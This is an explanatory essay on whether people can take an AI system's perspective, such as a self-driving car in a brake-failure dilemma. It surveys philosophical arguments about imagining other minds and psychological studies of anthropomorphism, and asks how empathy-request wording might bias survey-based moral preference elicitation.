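# Can people empathize with an AI system, and does asking them to do so bias their judgements about machine decisions?

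## What an empathy request asks for, and what would count as bias

Empathy is the capacity to share, imagine or care about what another individual thinks and feels, and psychologists have studied it mostly between people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help make decisions such as who receives a donated kidney and how a vehicle spreads risk among the people around it. Researchers who want these systems to act on human values often ask members of the public how a machine should decide. Some of their questions include an *empathy request*, which is any instruction or wording that invites people to adopt the machine's point of view or consider its feelings. It is unclear whether people can do this, and whether the attempt distorts their answers.

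Suppose that the brakes of a self-driving car fail. Five people are on the crossing ahead. The car can continue and kill them, or swerve onto the pavement and kill one person standing there. A researcher could put the case to a respondent in at least four ways:

- What should the car do?
- What would you do if you were the car?
- Imagine how the car's system sees the situation. What should it do?
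- What should the car's engineers program it to do?

These are different questions, though they are easy to read as paraphrases of one another. "What should the car do?" is a question about a norm, which the respondent can answer from an outside perspective. It doesn't instruct the respondent to empathize or to stay detached, so it can serve as the *neutral wording*.

"What would you do if you were the car?" changes two things at once. It puts the respondent in the car's place, and it replaces "should" with "would", so an honest answer predicts what the respondent would do. Someone may think the car should swerve but doubt they could bring themselves to do it. The wording also doesn't specify how much of themselves respondents should imagine keeping. If they keep their dread of killing, the question is effectively about a human driver whose body is the car.

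The instruction "Imagine how the car's system sees the situation" keeps the "should" but asks the respondent to take a viewpoint that may not exist. "Sees" could mean only that cameras send data to a computer, or it could mean that the car has conscious experience. The respondent has to choose between these meanings, usually without guidance.

In the engineers' version, the engineers decide instead of the car, long before any accident and for every car that will run the software. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested how this change affects people's answers, using a runaway mine train in place of a car. Four miners are trapped on the train, and diverting it onto a side rail would save them but kill one miner there. Each of 1,002 US adults read one version. When a repair robot stood at the switch, 78.7% said the robot should divert the train. Among those asked what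 the company's engineers should program the robot to do, 65.3% said to divert it. Another group read that the engineers had programmed the robot but judged the robot itself, and 68.3% of them said it should divert the train. So mentioning the programmers accounted for most of the drop.

Some participants in this experiment gave different answers even to "may" and "should" questions. Eighty-nine said that diverting the train was impermissible, then said in the next answer that it should happen anyway. However, Chen and Xie did not ask anyone to imagine being the robot, so their figures don't show what an empathy request does.

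### What the terms mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes four states that are often called "empathy". In emotional contagion, people catch a mood from those around them and experience it as their own. Empathy proper means resonating with another's thoughts or feelings while knowing that they are the other person's. Sympathy, which many psychologists call *empathic concern*, is a warm, other-directed feeling such as compassion, and it need not match anything the sufferer feels. Personal distress is a self-directed feeling of being upset by another's trouble. A mourner at a funeral can be in all four states within a minute, which is one reason early studies did not distinguish them. Researchers usually measure empathic concern by self-report. Davis's (1980) questionnaire asks about feelings of warmth, compassion and concern for others, and experimenters often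 ask participants to rate how tender or sympathetic they feel at that moment.

*Perspective taking* is the active consideration of what another individual thinks, feels or perceives. It does not require warmth, since poker players do it to win. It also differs from merely inferring a state of mind. Anyone who knows what depression is can conclude that a patient with that diagnosis feels sad, without imagining the patient's point of view. Similarly, an engineer can learn from a log file that a car classified a pedestrian as a plastic bag without taking the car's perspective.

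Experimenters usually induce perspective taking with a written instruction. *Imagine-other* instructions ask people to picture how another individual experiences a situation, while *imagine-self* instructions ask them to picture how they would feel in it themselves. "What would you do if you were the car?" is close to an imagine-self instruction, and "imagine how the car's system sees the situation" is an imagine-other instruction. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) gave people an imagine-other instruction about a software copy of a human brain that works in a factory, so the method can be used with artificial targets.

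Their factory worker suffers, though, and so do nearly all the targets in this line of research. In the brake-failure case, the car is about to do harm, and the people in danger are on the road. Philosophers call something that can do right or wrong a *moral agent*, and something that can be wronged a *moral patient*. A request to empathize with the car directs respondents' attention to the agent, which is not an obvious object of empathic concern. Some respondents may feel sorry for a car that "has to" choose. Others may go back to thinking about the pedestrians, which is sensible but doesn't follow the instruction.

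Philosophers sort machines into agents and patients, but other people need not. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) treats both as matters of degree within what psychologists call *mind perception*, which is how much agency (planning and acting) and how much experience (feeling and sensing) people attribute to an entity. A respondent might think that the car plans a good deal but feels nothing. *Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. It is not necessarily a mistake, since the thing may have some of those characteristics. Anthropomorphism is probably the easiest way to comply with an empathy request, because the only mind a respondent knows from the inside is a human one.

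The brake failure is a *sacrificial dilemma*, a case in which harming one person would save several. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes two main families of moral philosophy that researchers use to characterize what people say about such cases. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, and deontology judges them by duties and prohibitions. A *utilitarian* answer favours the best total outcome, so here the car swerves. A *deontological* answer follows a duty or prohibition, such as the one against killing, so here the car stays on course. These labels classify a respondent's answer, which doesn't reliably show the reason behind it. For example, a respondent who wants the car to swerve because cars must always yield at crossings has given a utilitarian answer but is following a rule.

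### Why anyone collects these judgements

*Moral preference elicitation* is the practice of collecting people's judgements on moral cases to guide or train a machine's decisions. Bonnefon and colleagues explain why experts' judgements alone are not enough. Ethicists disagree, and a German national committee could not settle whether a self-driving car should put its passengers or other road users first. Manufacturers know the technology best but are reluctant to take a position that might alienate customers. Buyers who dislike how the cars decide may refuse them, and then nobody gets the safety benefit. Pedestrians bear part of the risk without having bought anything. Researchers have therefore run large public exercises such as the Moral Machine, an online game that gathered roughly forty million decisions. How much weight the results should carry in policy is controversial. Bonnefon and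 colleagues suggest that a public consensus may settle a question on which experts reasonably disagree, provided that researchers first show it to be free of bias and robust across experimental designs. A consensus that depended on how the brake-failure question was worded would not meet that condition.

### Why the inside of the machine is hard to picture

Someone who imagines a human driver's point of view can draw on their own experience of fear, attention and haste, but they have much less to draw on when they imagine a self-driving car's. A modern AI system is typically a neural network, which is a very large set of simple calculations. It takes in numbers from a camera, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs other numbers that, in a car, might control the steering. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers, which are called weights. The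 procedure compares the network's output with a target, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting system may have no line of code that ranks five pedestrians above one.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are "sort of growing" their systems and have much less power to design specific behaviours than the makers of ordinary software do.

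Researchers partly understand how trained networks work. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, reports that when the model writes rhyming verse, it chooses the word that will end a line and then writes a line that leads to that word. Few people would have discovered this by imagining themselves as the model. In the same post, Anthropic admits that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. Most of this work concerns language models, but the difficulty comes from training and applies to any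 driving system that relies on a trained network.

A language model will readily explain a decision if the respondent asks, but Barez and colleagues warn that the explanation may reproduce how people explain their reasoning in the training text and may not match the computation that took place. A model's answers can also contradict each other when a question is rephrased. Targeted training can make self-reports more accurate, but the survey still treats them as weak evidence that needs independent checking. A respondent who relied on such a report might therefore be empathizing with a human-sounding story about the car.

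### Three standards of bias

An empathy request biases people's judgements if it makes their answers depart from some standard, and at least three standards could apply.

One standard is the answer that people give under neutral wording. A researcher randomly assigns respondents to answer either "What should the car do?" or the same question preceded by an empathy request, then compares the groups. Suppose 70% choose to swerve in one group and 60% in the other. The request has then changed the result by ten points. This standard is the easiest to apply, but it requires a proper neutral group. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) pooled experiments on empathic concern for people in distress. Participants told to imagine the other person's feelings reported more concern than those told to remain objective, by 0.68 standard deviations. Compared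 with receiving no instructions, however, imagining the other's feelings raised concern by only 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while trying to remain objective lowered it by 0.45. Most of the 0.68 difference therefore seems to come from the instructions to remain objective. (These figures are not corrected for publication bias. Corrections put the 0.68 anywhere from 0.05 upwards.) For imagine-self instructions, the kind closest to "if you were the car", McAuliffe and colleagues found only three comparisons with an uninstructed group, too few to pool.

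Those numbers concern feelings about human victims and should not be applied to judgements about cars. The lesson about study design still applies, because a study that compares "imagine being the car" only with "stay objective about the car" cannot show which instruction changed people's judgements. Even neutral wording is not completely neutral, since "What should the car do?" already presents the car as something that acts.

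A more demanding standard is the person's own considered judgement, the answer they would stand by after learning the relevant facts, hearing the other side and taking some time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes, for AI assistants, between a user's fleeting wants and the durable values the user would endorse on reflection. By this standard, an empathy request biases people if it moves them away from their considered judgement and helps if it moves them closer. The standard suits moral preference elicitation, since presumably nobody wants to program a fleet of cars according to passing reactions. But it is hard to apply, because some people have no settled view and the way a researcher guides their reflection may affect what they conclude.

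The remaining standard counts a judgement as biased if it rests on a false belief about the machine. Suppose that a respondent imagines being the car and decides that it should stay on course, because in a panic it would probably swerve too far. The car does not panic, so the judgement rests on a false belief, and a researcher can test how much that belief matters by correcting it and asking again. Neutral wording does not prevent such beliefs, since a respondent who was not asked to empathize may still suppose that engineers wrote a rule for exactly this accident. Chen and Xie did not tell participants whether their robot followed explicit rules or had learned from data, so each participant had to fill in that detail. The opacity of AI systems limits this standard, because nobody can yet tell whether some beliefs about a machine are true.

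The same person can count as biased by one standard and not by another. A respondent might first want the car to swerve, then try to see the scene through its cameras, realise that the system might be wrong about the five people, and want it to stay on course. Her answer has shifted from the neutral one, but it rests on a true belief, and she might well stand by it next month. Another respondent's answer doesn't shift, but he says "swerve" under both wordings because he wrongly assumes that the car is afraid of hitting a crowd.

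This is why random assignment can establish that the wording changed the answers, but not which answer is better. Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the lower of the two figures in the mine-train experiment (78.7% and 65.3%). Programming a robot may turn a tragic exception into a standing rule, or people may object to handing such decisions to a machine at all. If the worry about standing rules explains the gap, neither group need be biased, because they answered different questions. The direction of a shift does not show which answer is better either, because counting every move towards utilitarian answers as an improvement assumes that utilitarianism is correct, which is part of what respondents disagree about.

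The absence of a shift in the average answer is weak evidence too. If an empathy request moves a tenth of respondents towards swerving and another tenth against it, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. To find out more, a researcher would have to keep the final question word for word the same, vary only the sentence before it, ask respondents what they think the car is capable of, and ask them again after they have had time to think.

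## Philosophical arguments about imagining a machine's point of view

Philosophers have long argued about whether one mind can imagine a very different one. Most of them wrote about animals or other people, so their conclusions apply to a self-driving car only by extension.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gave the best-known argument for doubt. An organism has conscious experience, he writes, if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats are mammals, and hardly anyone doubts that they have experience. Yet most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar: they emit rapid, high-pitched shrieks and detect the echoes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

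1. People build what they imagine out of their own experience.
2. Bat sonar does not work like any human sense, and there is no reason to suppose that it feels like anything a human can experience or imagine.
3. Someone who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic learns, at most, what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does.
4. Adding to her own experience, subtracting from it or modifying it doesn't help, because she is still working with human material.
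5. So she can form only a schematic idea of what being a bat is like for the bat.

A schematic idea of a bat's experience might include the belief that bats feel some form of pain, fear and hunger, which people can infer from how bats are built and how they behave. But people cannot grasp how those states feel to a bat. In the brake-failure case, a respondent can imagine having cameras in her forehead and wheels for legs, but this shows her, at most, what it would be like for her to be built like a car.

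Nagel notes that some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of vocal clicks or cane taps, and that anyone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. Understanding is partial even between two people, and it becomes more partial as the difference between two beings grows. In *Embodied Constraints on Imagination*, Schoonen takes a stricter view, arguing that because people lack wings and sonar, no amount of trying will give them insight into bat-like experience. Echolocation by blind people seems to count against this view, since it gives at least some people a basis for imagining a bat's sonar.

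Nagel writes that intelligent Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience, but would be wrong to conclude that humans have none. Similarly, a respondent's inability to imagine anything from the car's point of view does not show that the car lacks one, just as imagining it vividly would not show that the car has one.

### Goldie on being in someone's shoes and being someone else

As Clavel-Vázquez and Clavel Vázquez explain in *Embodied imagination*, the philosopher Peter Goldie distinguished two ways of taking another person's perspective. "In-her-shoes imagining" means imagining yourself facing and responding to another person's circumstances. "Empathetic imagining" means imagining being that person, with her thoughts, desires and feelings. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between imagine-self and imagine-other instructions.

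Goldie later argued, in his essay "Anti-Empathy", that one can never fully succeed in imagining being someone else. The main step of his argument, which Ramirez, Elliott and Milam quote in *What it's like to be a _____*, is that a person's character shapes her thinking without being what she thinks about. Anyone who wants to imagine being her therefore has to take on the parts of her character that differ from his own, without being conscious of them as such. Maibom, in *Imagining Being Someone Else*, lists background beliefs, moods and attitudes among the things the person imagining would have to represent.

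A timid driver might leave a long gap because the road looks dangerous to him, without ever thinking "I am timid." A bold driver who imagines being him has to keep reminding herself to be timid, so her imagined deliberation includes a thought that his does not. She may still predict correctly that he will brake early. Goldie's argument therefore shows that her imagined deliberation differs from his, but not that it gives wrong answers.

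A car's trained weights are a little like such a background, because they determine what the car does without appearing in its output. A respondent who learns about them can only think *about* them. But Goldie's argument assumes that the background belongs to someone who deliberates consciously, and a car may not.

### Ramirez on simulation and theory

One account of how people predict what someone else will think or do is *simulation*, in which they use their own mind as a model. Emotion Researcher's *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy* describes them as imagining themselves in the other person's situation, noting what they would think there, and attributing that thought to the other person. The rival account is *theory*, in which they predict from general beliefs, such as the belief that people who miss a train are usually annoyed. Either method can be wrong, simulation when the two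 minds differ and theory when the general beliefs are false. A respondent who simulates the car asks what she would do with five people ahead of her. A respondent who uses theory might reason that computers count, so the car will harm the smaller number of people.

Ramirez (2017), in *Empathy and the Limits of Thought Experiments*, argues that some thought experiments require people to simulate a perspective mentally and make a judgement from within it, but that people rely on theory instead. He calls these thought experiments "perspectival". His examples include Philippa Foot's trolley problem, the model for many sacrificial dilemmas, and Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who must decide whether to shoot one captive so that nineteen others go free.

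Ramirez argues that a perspective includes features that are necessarily unconscious. People cannot consciously simulate these features, so they cannot fully simulate the perspective. Instead they use a theory to predict what they would do, or what they think they ought to do. These predictions are very prone to error and systematically mislead people. Ramirez concludes that people's answers have negligible value as evidence.

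In a 2023 podcast interview, Bye's *VR Renaissance in Moral Psychology, Perspectival Thought Experiments in Philosophy*, he gave the example of a person at the trolley switch. She has only seconds to act, which affects her judgement without her attending to it. Someone reading the story on paper can think about the time pressure, but this doesn't have the same effect. He also mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. Most people predict that they would refuse, but between two-thirds and 90% of Milgram's volunteers continued to the highest shock level, depending on the version of the experiment.

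Ramirez concedes that his argument does not apply to the many thought experiments that are not perspectival in the problematic way. He also concedes that virtual reality could solve the problem for some of those that are, because a headset can put people in the situation so that they don't have to imagine it.

Ramirez's later work narrows the second concession. In *Ethical issues with simulating the Bridge problem in VR*, he and LaBarge discuss the case in which the only way to stop a trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge. They argue that a simulation realistic enough to be informative is practically impossible to build, and that exposing people to one would be unethical. Virtual reality also changes a person's situation without changing the person. In an experiment by Sun Joo Ahn's team, participants got down on their hands and knees and saw themselves as a cow in a pasture. The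 team thought this would help people understand how a cow raised for meat would feel. Ramirez and colleagues reply that no simulation can give a human a cow's feelings. The same objection would apply to virtual embodiment in a robot.

How Ramirez's argument applies to a question depends on whether answering it requires taking the car's perspective. "What would you do if you were the car?" plainly does, but a respondent can answer "What should the car do?" as a bystander. Ramirez and LaBarge say that "should" questions have similar problems if answering them requires taking a perspective, as "Imagine how the car's system sees the situation. What should it do?" arguably does.

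The argument is weakest where it infers that people's judgements are worthless because their predictions are bad. Someone who wrongly predicts how she would have responded to Milgram's experimenter can still correctly judge that she should not have obeyed. Panic and haste explain why people act as they do, but they are often poor guides to what is right, so a moral judgement may lose little by leaving them out. Leaving them out may even help when people judge a self-driving car, because the car doesn't panic. The danger is that respondents will reason that panic and haste would affect the decision, and so include them anyway.

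### Imagination and the imaginer's body

Even a respondent who tries to simulate rather than theorize has to do so with a particular body and a particular past. Clavel Vázquez and Clavel-Vázquez (2023) base their argument on this in *Robustly embodied imagination and the limits of perspective-taking*. They focus on *experiential imagination*, which means imagining an experience from the inside to find out what it is like.

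They first argue that this kind of imagining is a form of exploration, in which people discover what they could do in a scene as they imagine it. Which possibilities occur to them depends on how they have moved, felt and dealt with others in the past, because imagination relies on many of the same mechanisms as perception. Their current bodily state also has an effect. Hunger, for instance, affects which snacks people choose in imagination. Explaining what someone will imagine therefore requires looking at the whole person and the social world they have lived in.

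Their main example is John, who wants to understand why his friend Anna is afraid to walk home alone at night. He imagines hearing footsteps, turning round, seeing a policeman and feeling reassured. Anna, imagining the same walk, grows tense at the sight of the policeman. John's experience has not prepared him to imagine that reaction. Imagination can also be useful when it draws on relevant experience. The climber Alex Honnold rehearsed his ropeless ascent of El Capitan by imagining the feel of each hold, and this worked because he had already climbed the wall. An occasional gym climber would learn little from the same exercise.

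Clavel Vázquez and Clavel-Vázquez conclude that imagining another perspective is unlikely to be accurate, though they do not call it impossible. They argue that it becomes less accurate the further the other's situation is from the imaginer's own. They write about differences between people, but if they are right, a car is presumably a much harder case, since it has neither a human body nor human experiences.

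Their remedy is also less useful for machines. They advise John to ask Anna and take her answer at face value, but a language model's account of itself should not be taken that way, for the reasons Barez and colleagues give.

Imagining someone's point of view inaccurately need not change a moral judgement. John could picture Anna's walk badly and still agree with her that the street needs better lighting. The argument gives a reason to distrust what respondents imagine about the car, but only an experiment can show whether their answers change as a result.

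### Can skill overcome the obstacles?

Roelofs (2024), in *Simulation trouble and gender trouble*, offers the most developed reply to this pessimism. The paper is about people whose experiences of gender differ, and it asks whether someone with enough information, practice and good faith could get another person's experience right. Roelofs separates three obstacles:

- **Missing ingredients.** The imaginer has never had some experience that she needs. A person who has always seen in black and white may be unable to imagine red. But David Hume granted that a person familiar with all the other blues could perhaps supply a single missing shade.
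- **Awkward combinations.** The imaginer has all the pieces but cannot put them together. Someone who loves gymnastics for its elegance may struggle to transfer that love to ice hockey.
- **Inappropriate backgrounds.** The imaginer combines the right pieces, but her own unnoticed assumptions and habits colour the result. This is John's problem.

Roelofs thinks missing ingredients are the most likely to be impossible to overcome, but that they matter least in practice between people, because what an experience means to someone is usually more important than exactly how it feels. People may be able to overcome awkward combinations with practice. Backgrounds matter a great deal, but people can slowly correct for them by listening to others, spending time with them and sharing some of their circumstances.

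The car presents all three obstacles. A respondent knows what it is like to be calm and can imagine a crash, but it is awkward to combine the two and imagine being perfectly calm while about to hit five people. She might get better at this. The background is harder, because she cannot live as a car for a month or ask other cars what she has missed. Roelofs's optimism also depends on how much people already share. If the car has experiences that no human has had, missing ingredients become the main obstacle.

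In *Bridging the Divide*, Kind (2021) asks for a deep but not complete understanding of the other perspective. Roelofs lets the standard vary with the purpose: a rough idea may be enough to move someone to help, while policy decisions based on another person's quality of life may require an accuracy that people rarely or never reach. Programming a fleet of cars is a policy decision, so any part of it based on what the situation is like for the car would presumably have to meet the stricter standard.

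### Dennett and understanding from outside

Another reply is that empathy doesn't require simulation. Tomasik (2016), in *First-Person vs. Third-Person Empathy*, distinguishes simulating another's experience as though it were one's own from noticing abstract features of how another creature behaves and processes information. A human who tries to imagine being a beetle attributes to it many mental processes that it lacks. She can still see that the beetle avoids harm, learns and seeks rewards, and conclude that its suffering matters. Tomasik admits that this kind of empathy feels less visceral. Someone who imagines being an AI system may attribute the wrong processes to it without attributing too many, since a large network can be very complex and still work unlike a brain.

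The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known method for predicting behaviour from outside. He distinguished three "stances". People who take the physical stance predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Those who take the design stance assume it will work as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Those who take the *intentional stance* treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it should believe, given its information, and what it should want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if the beliefs are true.

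Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. A player who has never seen its program can predict that it will move a threatened queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the queen is in danger. Dennett thought that any system people can reliably predict this way really has beliefs. Other philosophers disagree, but a player can use the method without settling the matter or supposing that the computer feels anxious. Even Nagel accepts that people could ascribe intentional states to robots that behaved like humans but experienced nothing. He adds that such robots may be impossible, but that analysing the concept of experience could not show this.

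The intentional stance can lead to wrong predictions. If the car has classified a pedestrian as a plastic bag, a respondent who assumes it knows about the pedestrian will predict the wrong manoeuvre. If training has produced an objective slightly different from the one its developers wanted, she will be wrong more often, and in ways that are harder to spot. With a clock, she could use the design stance and predict its behaviour from its design, but nobody designed the details of a trained network. Even when the intentional stance lets her correctly predict that the car will swerve, it doesn't tell her whether it should.

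### Three possibilities for an AI system

The strength of these arguments depends on what the AI system is like, and there is no accepted test for experience in a machine. The system may have experience unlike ours, or it may have none, in which case there is no experience to share. But a system without experience, such as a car, may well have information and objectives that people can reason about. These cases should be treated separately because a respondent may learn a good deal by considering the car's information even if it has no feelings.

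If the car has no experience, Nagel's bat is a misleading comparison, because Nagel was writing about experience that exists but is hard to reach. In that case, there is no perspective to take when imagining being the car, in Goldie's sense, and imagining oneself in its place produces a description of a human driver. Any fear or reluctance in the picture comes from the imaginer's own history, as Clavel Vázquez and Clavel-Vázquez would expect. The skill and effort that Roelofs discusses cannot make the picture more accurate, and they could do harm. Clavel Vázquez and Clavel-Vázquez suggest that people may overestimate what imagination teaches them and become overconfident, so a respondent who has worked hard at picturing the car's dread may believe more firmly, and falsely, that the car feels it. Ramirez's claim that people end up using theory is trivially true here, because there is no inner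 perspective to simulate. People can still use the intentional stance to predict what the car will do.

If a machine has experience unlike ours, Nagel's argument applies fully, and arguably more strongly than it does to bats. People can credit bats with some kind of pain and hunger because bats are mammals with nervous systems similar to ours. A self-driving car has no such similarity to us. Behaviour is a poor guide too, since a language model may talk about fear because its training text does. People would therefore have little basis for even a schematic idea of what the machine experiences.

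Goldie's problem gets worse because the imaginer would not know which traits to take on. Ramirez's gets worse because the unconscious part of the perspective need not resemble anything in a human. The pessimism about bodies is most plausible here, and the missing ingredients may be impossible to supply. Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" as a way forward, which would describe the structure of experiences without relying on empathy or imagination, but he expected it to leave something out even when applied to humans. People could still use the intentional stance to predict what the car would do, but not to learn how it felt. That would be a serious omission if they were asked to empathize out of concern for the car as a possible moral patient.

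If the respondent only wants to know what the car detects and what it is set up to achieve, most of the objections don't apply. Nagel sees no comparable barrier to learning about a bat's nervous system, which scientists can study from any point of view. Clavel Vázquez and Clavel-Vázquez explicitly exclude imagining *that* something is the case from their objection. Goldie's worry about dragging the background into the foreground doesn't apply either, because someone who predicts the car from outside can write down its priorities without distorting them. Ramirez's warning about theory still applies, since people may have bad theories of machines, but he is mainly concerned with theories that people hold about themselves under pressure. Engineers can compare a theory about a car with its logs, and researchers can test how accurately people predict machines. Effort also helps, though it goes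 into learning how the system works.

On this reading, a respondent has the best chance of following the instruction "Imagine how the car's system sees the situation." Researchers could tell her that the cameras have detected five shapes on the crossing and that the software estimates a 60% chance that they are people. That information is relevant to whether the car should swerve into someone who is certainly there, and she can consider it without imagining that she is a car.

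## Surveys and laboratory measures of how people react to machines unprompted

Some people feel for machines even when nobody asks them to. In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) recount a study of robot vacuum cleaner owners. The owners felt sorry for the robot when it got stuck under a chair and grieved when it needed repair, and one of them called it "my BABY". Asking people to empathize adds to whatever reactions they already have, so the effect of asking is hard to judge without knowing those reactions.

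### Why people attribute human qualities to machines

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) set out a three-factor theory that psychologists often use to explain anthropomorphism. According to the theory, people cannot observe what goes on inside another agent, so they reason from what they know about humans, especially themselves. They do this with machines as well as with other people, but how readily they do it depends on three factors.

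In one theory of anthropomorphism, three factors make people more likely to see a machine as human. The first is how easily the machine brings humans to mind, since a face, a voice or a gesture makes people more likely to apply what they know about humans. The second is the wish to understand, predict and control what the machine does, called effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, which gives people who lack social contact more reason to find it in a machine. The second factor is the most relevant to self-driving cars, because anyone standing in front of one wants to know what it will do next, whereas the car has no face and few people would turn to it for friendship.

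This is why people tend to anthropomorphize opaque systems. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. An engineer with access to the logs might find that the software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian. A passenger doesn't have that explanation, so she may decide that the car "got nervous". For this to happen, she must also care what the car will do. In the brake-failure case, lives depend on a decision that nobody can easily explain, so respondents have both reasons to think of the car in human terms.

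*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reviews the evidence for this part of the theory. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed 30 people a film of moving geometric shapes. All but one described a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings. Heider thought that if viewers didn't attribute motives to the shapes, the film would look like a jumble of unrelated movements.

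Later studies used machines. Waytz and his colleagues found that the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more mind they attributed to them. That is only a correlation, but in three further studies, participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. Unpredictable machines also produced more activity in brain regions that people use when thinking about minds. Another experiment kept the robot the same and varied only whether participants were paid to predict what it would do. Those who were paid anthropomorphized it more.

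Bad outcomes seem to have a similar effect. In experiments by Morewedge, people played games for money against an unknown opponent. When they lost or got an unfair share, they were more likely to conclude that the opponent had intentions and was not just a computer. A fatal accident is much worse than a lost game, so respondents may be especially inclined to look for intentions behind it.

Thinking of a machine in human terms also makes people feel they understand it. Waytz and his colleagues showed participants short films of animated shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock that moves around and a humanoid robot. Participants wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. They said they understood the humanized ones better and could predict them better. But the researchers did not check their predictions, and Waytz says it is unclear whether anthropomorphism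 gives people real mastery, such as a better chance of beating a chess computer, or only an illusion of control. The experiment also had no uninstructed group, so the objective writing may account for the difference.

### What people attribute to particular machines

The theory explains when people are likely to see a mind in a machine, but not how much of one. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* by asking 975 people in the United States to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, a robot puppy called Jennie, and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. The other entities included a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation, and an adult human.

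Each participant saw a random half of the entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. They answered two questions about each of four qualities, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Agency: how far can it make plans and work towards goals, and exercise self-control?
- Experience: how far can it feel physical or emotional pain, and pleasure?
- Moral agency: how wrong would it be for it to harm a person, and how far would it deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome?
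- Moral patiency: how wrong would it be to harm it, and how far does it deserve moral concern?

The average ratings covered these ranges:

| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest-rated other entity | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla car, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | 94.3 |
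| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | 95.4 |

Participants attributed very little experience to any of the machines. ChatGPT's rating was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's, and even Jennie scored far below an ant. The Roomba scored lowest of the AIs, although some owners grieve over robot vacuums like it. This contrast may be partly because the owners had lived with their robots, while most of the raters were probably thinking about a picture and two sentences. But it also suggests that people can feel sorry for a machine without believing that it feels anything.

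More surprisingly, the Tesla's moral agency rating was about the same as a chimpanzee's, even though the description said that the car drives "with human supervision". Perceived planning ability does not explain this, because Cicero had the highest agency rating of any AI but scored above only two others on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of the harm a machine could cause may matter. The wording of the questions may matter too, since someone could answer that it would be very wrong for the car to harm a person while thinking mainly of the person, or of Tesla's engineers. The researchers concede that their questions cannot fully separate the machine from its owners and developers, but a further analysis persuaded them that this was unlikely to explain the results.

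Across the AIs, when agency ratings were equal, an experience rating ten points higher went with a moral patiency rating about 4.3 points higher on average and a moral agency rating about 2.6 points higher. If asking people to empathize with a car led them to attribute more feeling to it, their moral ratings might therefore rise too. However, these are correlations, and agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency. The ratings also don't show what participants thought the car should do in an accident.

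### How attributions changed between 2021 and 2023

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks representative samples of US adults some of the same questions in different years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares its results from late 2021 (1,232 people) with those from spring 2023 (1,169 people). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

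On a scale from 0 to 100, average ratings of current AIs rose from 34.3 to 36.8 for experiencing emotions, from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings, and from 62.7 to 67.1 for thinking analytically. These increases were statistically significant but small. Answers to an established set of questions about whether machines have consciousness, intentions and emotions did not change significantly. Neither did answers to a direct question about whether any existing AI is sentient, which the survey defined as being able to have positive and negative experiences. In 2023, 18.8% answered yes, 42.2% answered no and 39.0% were not sure. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so these figures may not match opinion today.

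Even without a request to empathize, how much feeling people attribute to machines depends on how researchers ask. The AIMS averages are much higher than those of Ladak and colleagues. In a supplementary 2023 wave of the AIMS survey, respondents gave large language models an average of 31.9 out of 100 for having feelings, whereas Ladak and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT about as low as a rock for pain and pleasure. People may find it easier to attribute "feelings" to a general category of machine than to attribute pain to a named product. Ladak and colleagues' participants also rated rocks and people on the same scale, which may have led them to place machines near the bottom. The AIMS average could combine many zeros with a few very high ratings, so it does not show that most people think a language model has some feelings.

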